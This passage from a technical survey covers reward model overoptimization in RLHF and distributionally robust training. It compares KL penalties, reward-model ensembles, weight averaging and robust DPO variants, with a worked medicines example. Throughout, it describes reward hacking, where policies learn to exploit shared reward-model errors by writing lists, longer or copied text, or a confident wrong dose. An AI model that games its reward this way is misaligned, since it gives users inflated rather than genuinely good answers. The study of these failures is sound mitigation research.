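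Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a simulation, because human labels would have cost too much. In place of people, a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used most of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks one.

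Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold scores fit two formulas:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the second, quality returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more training labels gave better results and less overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

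### The default of staying close to the starting model

Most developers limit overoptimization with a penalty that needs no uncertainty estimate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most popular version in 2026 is still a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the policy receives

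reward = score − β log(P_trained(y | x) / P_start(y | x))

where β is now the weight of the penalty. If training has made an answer 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is 6.9. A weight of 0.01 then deducts 0.07 points, and a weight of 0.2 deducts 1.4.

The KL penalty takes little computation, but if a correct answer and a wrong one have both become 1,000 times as likely, it deducts the same amount from each. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

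### Subtracting for disagreement

An ensemble of reward models lets the developer reduce the reward only where the members disagree. There are two common rules:

penalized reward = mean score − *k* × standard deviation of the scores

worst-member reward = lowest score

Suppose three reward models score three answers to a question about the dose of a new drug, and *k* is 1.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalized reward | Lowest score |
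|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plainly worded | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 1.9 |
| Wrong dose, assertive tone | 4.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| Long list that leaves out the dose | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.08 | 2.92 | 2.9 |

Of the first two answers, the one with the wrong dose has the higher mean score. The penalty reverses this ranking for any *k* above about 0.36, and so does the worst-member rule. Neither rule helps in choosing between the first answer and the list. All three members have learned to score lists highly, so they overrate this one by a similar amount, which leaves little disagreement to penalize.

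The rules also require the members' scores to be on a common scale, which training on preference comparisons does not guarantee. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) handle this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

### Simulated and human preferences

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues, but subtracted the variance instead of the standard deviation. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from one pretrained model with different random seeds. The main experiments used members with 44 million parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and a gold model with seven billion. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

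In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, but simply averaging the ensemble's rewards did when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a KL penalty 20 times as large, and the policy ended up clearly worse. This is the best evidence that an ensemble can do something the default penalty can't. But in a simulation, the gold model's score defines quality, so a bias that every proxy learns from the gold model never appears as an error.

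Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed more on summaries that a policy had written after training, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

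The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to pick the best of several summaries. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting policy. Each ensemble in the table uses the plain mean of its members' scores.

| Reward model (three billion parameters each) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
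| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that shared pretraining makes ensemble members too similar. It also raises doubts about how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as the more cautious rules, or nearly as well, and taking the lowest score generally did worse. Most of the gain in these experiments therefore came from averaging out the members' separate errors, which does not require measuring their disagreement.

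Averaging can't remove the errors that members share. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of a *K*-member average has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*)

With five members, the variance of the ensemble mean is 0.44σ² for a correlation of 0.3 and 0.84σ² for a correlation of 0.8. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses ensembles through such covariances but does not treat them as a complete model of the problem, because training a policy is in effect a search for errors.

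Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that even the separately pretrained members shared. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

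The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They suspect that dropout and epistemic neural networks have the same weakness but did not test either.

The KL penalty would not reliably stop the lists either. If the starting policy also wrote lists 8% of the time, training could raise that share to 50% with a KL divergence of only about 0.6, while some of Coste and colleagues' training runs went past 150. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty would be about 0.006 points per answer. A developer would catch this error more easily by tracking the share of answers that are lists.

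### Averaging the models instead of their scores

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) combines several reward models into one by averaging their parameters. This works only if the models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close enough for the average to work. Scoring an answer then takes one forward pass, however many models were averaged.

In a simplified mathematical model, they show how averaging the models' parameters differs from averaging their scores. If a fraction *p* of fine-tuning runs learn to use some feature of the text, that feature has weight *p* in the average score but *p*² in the averaged model. A feature that a fifth of the runs learn has weight 0.2 in the average score and 0.04 in the averaged model. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight in both.

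The researchers trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and used a large language model to supply the labels and judge the results. A policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. Averaging ten reward models delayed the eventual collapse in quality but did not raise peak quality. Averaging the models' parameters also beat averaging their scores, but only in a comparison with a two-member ensemble.

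An averaged reward model is a single model, so it has no disagreement between members from which to estimate uncertainty. Ramé and colleagues also expect it to keep any preference for longer responses that all the original models share. The success of averaging is further evidence that developers can reduce overoptimization without measuring uncertainty.

### Fresh labels and other forms of caution

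Work from 2025 and 2026 compares ensembles with stronger alternatives. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected new preference labels on the current policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model, and trained the policy again. Pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from its original state worked best. After one round, heavy optimization left the policy worse than it was at the start. After four rounds it no longer did, although some overoptimization remained.

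They also tried averaging the scores of the reward models from successive rounds. With models of 70 million parameters, averaging was no better than using only the latest reward model. With 160 million, averaging and the worst-member rule both did almost as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round. For the medicines developer, 1,000 new comparisons would take about two days of the pharmacists' time, so it could realistically collect new labels instead of using an ensemble. Restarting the policy also matters, because policies that had already overoptimized seldom recovered in later rounds.

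Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, address the choice between the ensemble rules. They imagine an adversary that can shift probability toward low scores but pays for each shift, and derive the reward that remains:

cautious reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

This quantity approaches the mean score when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The researchers suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as β, so the developer has one fewer number to tune.

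That suggestion can fail badly when the weight β is small. For the wrong-dose answer in the example, a β of 0.1 gives 0.61 by the exact formula, just above the lowest member's score of 0.5. The variance version gives about −13.8, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the variance version is too cautious when β is small, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles. With five members, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so a developer should still tune the penalty on labeled answers.

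Other methods try to be cautious without an ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a single reward model to minimize

(average score of best-of-*n* answers − average score of reference answers) + weight × loss on the preference data

The first part lowers the scores of the selected answers, and the second keeps the model consistent with people's recorded choices. The long list would lose its high score unless the preference data supported it. On Reddit posts, the share of selected summaries that beat human-written ones rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning against this reward model also worked well without a KL penalty and produced a good policy far from the starting one. This supports their argument that a KL penalty can rule out good policies and also fail to stop bad ones.

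Two more methods penalize unfamiliar answers, which could catch an error that all members of an ensemble share. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses its measure of policy drift as a penalty on the reward. For a linear final layer, such a penalty bounds how much the score could fall if the layer's weights were wrong by a limited amount. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a novelty signal as the penalty in best-of-*n* selection. It proves that this improves on ordinary selection in a theoretical model that its appendix describes as a deliberate simplification.

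Staying close to the starting model can cause problems in later training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on a fixed dataset showed more reward hacking when training continued on fresh responses. A large KL penalty is therefore not necessarily the safe choice for a developer who plans further training.

Better uncertainty estimates may still help. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses calibrated uncertainty to reweight scores in GRPO, and reports less reward hacking than with standard GRPO on three datasets. But *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common uncertainty methods for reward models and finds that model size and starting checkpoint had the largest effect on performance. Starting from a model already tuned for reward modeling would have improved much of the earlier work. The comparison did not include policy training,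 so it does not show which method best prevents overoptimization.

### When an ensemble earns its cost

Heads that share one network take far less compute to run than separate reward models, and may work as well. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three small heads on one shared model led to gold scores similar to those from three full reward models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters prevented reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

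The medicines developer should start with one good reward model, a small KL penalty, and regular new labels on the current policy's answers. If the reward model already has epistemic heads for choosing what to label, using their disagreement as a penalty adds almost no overhead and is worth trying. Separate reward models, ideally built on different pretrained models, make more sense when labels are noisy and new ones are hard to get.

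The developer can first do two short training runs, one with the ensemble's mean as the reward and one with the penalized reward, and have pharmacists compare a few hundred answers from each without knowing which run produced which answer. If the two do equally well, the developer can drop the penalty and try averaging the reward models' parameters, provided they were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

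## Training for the worst case without uncertainty estimates

Subtracting reward where ensemble members disagree protects a policy only against errors that the members don't share. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the developer specifies a set of distributions that the model might face, and training minimizes the loss on the worst one. This requires neither ensemble disagreement nor any other estimate of the model's uncertainty.

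### The worst distribution in a named set

Ordinary training looks for the model θ with the lowest average loss on the training data. DRO looks for

min over θ of (max over distributions Q in the set of the average loss of θ on Q)

Researchers call this the *uncertainty set*. It is the developer's assumption about how the inputs might change. The name is confusing here because the set doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty.

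In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of some predefined groups. Suppose 95% of the medicines developer's training questions are about adults and 5% are about children, and two candidate judges have these losses:

| | Adults | Children | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.205 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training selects model A, and group DRO selects model B. The loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group, and group DRO's objective reduces to minimizing the worst group's loss.

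Which model performs better in use depends on the actual shift. Model B has the lower average loss only if more than one question in seven is about a child. If the developer were sure that the share would stay below 10%, it could use a set with that limit. The worst losses would then be 0.18 for A and 0.21 for B, so the developer would choose A. The developer cannot determine from either model which set is right.

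### The group DRO update

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the algorithm that most later work uses. It gives each group *g* a weight *q*_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and solves

min over θ of (max over *q* of Σ *q*_g L_g(θ))

where L_g is the average loss on group *g*. The simplest way to maximize over *q* would be to put all the weight on whichever group is worst at the moment. An earlier algorithm did roughly this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm takes a small step towards the worst group instead. We can derive the step by maximizing the weighted loss minus a penalty for moving away from the old weights:

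Σ *q*_g L_g − (1/η) KL(*q* ‖ old *q*)

The solution is proportional to the old weight times e^(ηL_g), where η is the step size. Each round of training therefore has four parts:

1. Compute the loss L_g of each group.
2. Multiply each weight *q*_g by e^(ηL_g).
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters by a gradient step on Σ *q*_g L_g.

Suppose training starts from model A with equal weights and a step size of 1. After one round, the weight on children's questions rises from 0.5 to 0.69. If the losses have hardly changed, it rises to 0.83 after the second round. The weight keeps growing until the loss on children's questions falls to match the loss on adults' questions.

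When the loss is a convex function of the parameters, averaging the models from *T* rounds gives a worst-case loss that approaches the lowest possible, with an error proportional to 1/√*T*. This guarantee doesn't apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

Choosing the weights once is not a reliable substitute for updating them during training. In the convex case, some fixed weights lead to the same model as DRO, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

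### Memorized examples and strong regularization

They tested the algorithm on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label. Each combination of label and irrelevant feature is a group. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model has to recognize blond hair, and fewer than 1% of the training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

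The table shows *worst-group accuracy*, the test accuracy on whichever group a model handles worst.

| | Ordinary, full training | Group DRO, full training | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. Every model classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. Once all the group losses are close to zero, step 2 multiplies every weight by about 1, so group DRO no longer shifts weight toward any group. The models still failed on new examples from the rare groups because large networks can memorize their training data, and these had memorized the rare examples instead of learning a rule that covers those groups.

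Stopping training early prevents memorization, and so does a much stronger penalty on large parameter values. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues had to raise that penalty to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual strength. A model trained this way can't fit every example. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training fit the rare group poorly, reaching only 35.7% accuracy on its worst group's *training* examples, while group DRO reached 97.5%.

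Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To compensate, the researchers added C/√*n*_g to each group's loss, where *n*_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The added term is ten times as large for a group of 100 examples as for a group of 10,000. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

After a wider search over settings, group DRO beat ordinary training on the worst group by 11 to 41 percentage points, while its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower. That is worthwhile for a developer who cares about rare failures. But the improvement depends on strong regularization, which a developer tuning for average accuracy would have no reason to use, so someone who tries group DRO with default settings could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

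### Sets that need no groups

Group labels are expensive to collect. To use group DRO on its preference data, the medicines developer would need to know the patient's age group for every training question. Other versions of DRO build the set of distributions from the training data alone.

One kind of set is a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance ρ of the training data. With KL divergence as the distance, the adversary chooses a weight for each training example to make the loss as large as possible. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, show how to turn this into a formula that a developer can minimize. For a multiplier λ on the distance limit, the worst weights are

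weight of example *i* ∝ e^(loss_i/λ)

and substituting them gives the dual form of the problem:

worst-case loss = min over λ > 0 of (λ log(average of e^(loss/λ)) + λρ)

The maximum over all possible distributions has become a minimum over a single number, λ. In practice, developers often fix λ and ignore ρ. A small λ puts nearly all the weight on the hardest examples, and a large one gives ordinary training. The first term has the same form as the cautious reward that Hahami and colleagues derived for ensembles, except that the sign differs and the average is over training examples instead of reward models.

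A second option is to minimize the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss on the fraction α of training examples with the highest loss. If children's questions make up 5% of the data, the hardest 5% of all questions must have an average loss at least as high as theirs. Minimizing the loss on the hardest 5% therefore limits the average loss on children's questions, even though nobody has labeled which questions are children's. The limit may be loose, because the hardest 5% can include any kind of question.

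### Just Train Twice

In experiments, the worst-fraction objective does little for rare groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, compared it with group DRO and with a simpler method of their own, which works in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model briefly, and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model on the same data, with each listed example repeated several times.

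The first stage is brief because a model with little training tends to learn the easy but unreliable feature, such as the background, and to fail on examples where that feature is misleading. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The fourth dataset, CivilComments, is used to classify online comments as toxic or not, and its groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
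|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Worst fraction | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, without group labels on the training data. On Waterbirds, the worst group made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the list of errors. When the researchers swapped every listed example for another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The list therefore seems to work as a rough substitute for group labels, and it seems to matter little which examples from each group it contains. On MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 2.2% of the list, the method closed about half of the gap.

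Just Train Twice keeps its list fixed during the second stage, whereas the worst fraction changes at every step. On Waterbirds, the worst fraction shifted back and forth between groups and at times included as little as 20% of the rarest group. Just Train Twice also did worse when Liu and colleagues recomputed its list often, with worst-group accuracy of 88.6% when they did so every 50 passes over the data and 77.1% when they did so every 10.

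The method still needs some group labels to choose its settings, such as the length of the first stage. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, lower than ordinary training in the table. A small validation set can be enough. On Waterbirds, 119 labeled photographs worked, but accuracy fell to 76.0% with half as many. The medicines developer's pharmacists could label 119 questions by patient group in a morning, but someone would first have to suspect that patient group matters.

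### Simple balancing as a rival

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) argue in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that much of this complexity is unnecessary. They compared group DRO and Just Train Twice against two kinds of balancing. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, and reweighting draws examples from each group or class equally often. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times.

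| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting by class | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampling by group | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Ordinary training does far better here than in the previous table, with 79.7% on CelebA compared with 47.2%, probably because of a more thorough search for settings. Researchers had been comparing new methods with a weak baseline. The stronger one removes almost all of the advantage of Just Train Twice, which on average does worse than simply balancing the classes.

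Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI, where it leads the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this lead is related to negation words being useful for only a small part of that dataset. Without MultiNLI, subsampling would have the highest average by about one point, and it trains roughly seven times as fast. On Waterbirds, subsampling discards all but 224 of the 4,795 photographs and still does as well as any other method.

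Discarding 95% of the data can help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves why for a simple case, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on the most extreme examples. When the data have heavy tails, a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one and pushes the boundary into the small group's region. Cutting the large group to the size of the small one removes this imbalance.

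Later methods have mostly tried to keep the benefit of group labels while using fewer of them. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes a method that uses a small labeled set to train a model to predict groups, then runs group DRO on the predictions. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) addresses group DRO's tendency to overfit small groups by training most of the network on one part of the data and the final layer on another, so the final layer learns from examples that the rest of the network has not memorized. This method compared favorably with group DRO and Just Train Twice.

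All the methods Idrissi and colleagues tested still depended on group labels in the validation set. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. The medicines developer should therefore use its first group labels for a validation set, try balancing, and move on to group DRO only if worst-group accuracy is still low.

### Examples that are hard for the wrong reason

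An example can have a high loss because it is rare, because its label is wrong, or because people disagree about it. Versions of DRO that don't use groups treat all three alike.

Suppose a batch contains 99 preference comparisons with a loss of 0.1 each and one with a loss of 5, because a pharmacist clicked on the wrong answer. With λ = 1, the KL formula gives that comparison 58% of the total weight, so the update mostly trains the model to repeat the mistake. Group DRO is less vulnerable because it averages the loss within each group before weighting the groups, which dilutes a few errors in a large group.

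Zhu and colleagues try to protect the KL version with DoRA, a method that trains a classifier to recognize responses from a trusted source, such as responses people preferred. DoRA then multiplies each example's loss by a factor that is low when the responses look unlike the trusted ones. If the mislabeled comparison got a factor of 0.2 and the others a factor of 1, its effective loss would be 1 and its share of the weight would fall from 58% to 2.4%.

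The researchers tested DoRA on a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Adding it to DPO raised the win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 74.8% to 75.4% for Mistral-7B, a difference well within the margin of error. An older method that assumes a fixed share of reversed labels did better on Mistral, at 77.8%. DoRA also brings back a problem that DRO is supposed to solve. If the trusted responses are nearly all about adults, the classifier may give a correct answer about a child's dose the same low factor as a mislabeled one.

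DRO can also put too much weight on pairs that people disagree about. If the pharmacists are evenly split between two answers, no judge can get its average log loss on that pair below log 2, or about 0.69, so DRO will keep raising the pair's weight even if the judge has nothing left to learn about it. This is the same mistake as choosing which pairs to label by their total uncertainty, and it can affect group DRO too if one group's questions are more divisive than the others'.

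One remedy is to measure how far each group's loss is above the level a good model could reach. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023), a method for choosing the mixture of pretraining data, estimates this gap using a reference model. It trains a small model with group DRO over sources such as web pages, books and code, and gives a source more weight when the small model does much worse on it than the reference model. A larger model then trains on the resulting mixture. Minimax regret, an objective from reinforcement learning, similarly compares a policy's performance with the best achievable performance.

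In reasoning training, a worst-case objective over single problems would concentrate on math problems the model never solves, because they have the highest possible loss. But with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. A developer who wants worst-case training on such tasks should define groups by topic and check that the model solves at least some problems in each.

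### Robust preference training

Since 2025, several teams have applied DRO to the preference comparisons that developers use to train reward models and policies. Most of these methods use a ball around the training data, because preference datasets rarely record who the annotators were.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two robust versions of DPO. KLDPO uses a KL ball. It computes the DPO loss of every comparison, gives each one a weight proportional to e^(loss/τ), and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, where τ plays the role of λ. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the training examples to turn one distribution into another. It can therefore include comparisons that are similar to the training examples but not among them. Searching over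 all of these is impractical, so WDPO uses an approximation:

loss = DPO loss + ρ × √(average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the example)

The second term is large when a small change to an example would change its loss a lot.

The experiments tested the methods on preferences that differed from those used in training. In the first, a small GPT-2 model learned from comparisons that rewarded text for expressing mostly fear and a little anger, and the evaluation gradually shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO got steadily worse as the evaluation moved away from the training mixture, while both robust versions stayed stable. In the second, a one-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on pairs of objectives from a reward model, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions scored higher than DPO on all five evaluation objectives, three of which were absent from training.

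The third test used six public benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KLDPO scored up to 0.75 on instruction following, compared with 0.62 with ordinary DPO, and up to 0.24 on mathematics, compared with 0.03. But on multistep reasoning it scored at most 0.36, compared with 0.44. These benchmarks measure ability rather than a change in anyone's preferences. The mathematics score of 0.03 also suggests that ordinary DPO had damaged the model, so KLDPO may have preserved abilities rather than added them. Only the model's scores from before preference training could settle this.

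*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) makes reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO robust to a change in prompts. It limits the change to a total variation distance of ρ, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. In a batch of ten comparisons, each starts with a weight of 0.1. With ρ = 0.2, the worst case moves all the weight of the two easiest comparisons to the hardest, raising its weight to 0.3. With ρ = 1, the model trains only on the hardest comparison in each batch.

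The reward models were trained on 400,000 comparisons, starting from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark whose comparisons come from other sources.

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
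| ρ = 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| ρ = 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

The best setting raised the average by 0.6 points, which is about the size of the standard errors. The gain on reasoning is larger, but most of it came from one of seven subsets, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7% in a single run. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the average by 12 points, as one would expect if the hardest comparison in a batch is often mislabeled or divisive.

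Robust DPO was less fragile. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations absent from training, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% with ρ = 0.4. But accuracy on new examples from the training distribution rose slightly more, from 60.9% to 64.5% with ρ = 1.0. Protection against distribution shift can't explain that gain, so concentrating on hard comparisons may have been a better way to train this model.

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, start from a different training method, REBEL. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the policy learns to match the difference:

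loss = ((1/η) × (change in log P(response 1) − change in log P(response 2)) − (reward 1 − reward 2))²

With η = 1, if one response scores 2 points higher than the other, its probability relative to the other's should grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Sahu and Wells made robust versions of this loss with Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared balls. The chi-squared distance averages the squared relative change in each example's probability, and its dual also requires searching over only one number.

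The researchers trained a billion-parameter Llama model on one set of prompts, using scores from a reward model, then tested it on human preference pairs from another dataset. A policy won on a pair if training had raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Ordinary REBEL won on 73.8% of pairs, and the robust versions won on 76.1% (Wasserstein), 76.4% (KL) and 77.3% (chi-squared). Each figure has a margin of more than one point, so the ranking of the three robust versions is uncertain, although the chi-squared version was also the most stable when the researchers repeated the test with fear and anger. The test measures how the policy ranks existing responses, not the quality of what it writes.

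The two teams also disagree about how much data robust training needs. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in WDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as *n*^(−1/4) with *n* comparisons, compared with *n*^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At those rates, halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. Sahu and Wells point out a gap in that proof, which establishes a bound for fixed parameters and then applies it to parameters chosen from the data. They supply the missing step and prove the *n*^(−1/2) rate for robust REBEL with Wasserstein and KL balls. The slower rate was therefore probably due to the proof technique rather than to robustness itself. Both results assume a policy much simpler than a language model, with log-probabilities that are linear in a fixed set of features.

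| Method | Set | Shift in the test | Gain over the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDPO and KLDPO | Wasserstein or KL ball | Different mixtures of objectives, and new objectives | Higher reward away from the training mixture |
| Robust reward model | Total variation ball | Comparisons from other sources | 0.6 points on average |
| Robust DPO | Total variation ball | New conversations | Up to 3.3 points |
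| Robust REBEL | Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball | Human preferences from another dataset | 2.3 to 3.5 points |
| DPO with DoRA | KL ball, adjusted by trusted responses | None beyond noise in the data | 0.6 and 2.5 points |

These gains are modest but mostly point in the same direction, and none of the methods needs an ensemble. The main doubt is how a developer would choose the size of the ball. In experiments by Mandal and colleagues, the best ρ was 0.2 for reward models, 0.4 for robust DPO on MT-Bench and 0.8 on a third dataset. The researchers could identify these values only because they had test data from after the shift. A developer without such data has to guess, and guessing 0.4 for a reward model would have given much worse results than ordinary training.

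A developer that knows the groups can also use them when training on preferences. Xu and colleagues describe two worst-case methods from 2024. One keeps a separate DPO loss for each group's comparisons and trains on the worst weighting of these losses, as in group DRO. The other has no group labels, so it sorts the comparisons into subpopulations, learns a reward function for each, and trains the policy to serve the worst-off subpopulation. The second method might suit the medicines developer if hospital and community pharmacists want different answers. It would produce a policy that both groups find tolerable, though it may not be either group's favorite.

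### Inputs outside the set

DRO gives no protection against distributions outside its uncertainty set. If no training question mentions a newly approved drug, group DRO can't give weight to questions about it, however it mixes the questions about adults and children. KL and chi-squared balls have the same limit, because both distances are infinite for any distribution that includes an input absent from the training data.

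A total variation ball contains some distributions with new inputs, but Mandal and colleagues' algorithm can only reweight the comparisons in each batch, so it never trains on those inputs. A Wasserstein ball contains distributions with new inputs close to the training examples, but similar inputs can require very different answers. Two questions that differ only in a drug's name are nearly identical as text, but the safe doses may differ by a factor of a hundred. WDPO's penalty discourages the loss from changing quickly between such questions, but it doesn't supply the correct dose for the second question.

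Group DRO can also miss failures inside a named group. Suppose the judge has a loss of 0.1 on 98% of children's questions and 3.0 on the other 2%, which concern newborns. The group's average loss is only 0.16, so training will shift its weight to another group. A developer who notices the problem can make newborns a separate group. Reweighting also doesn't help when the correct answers change.

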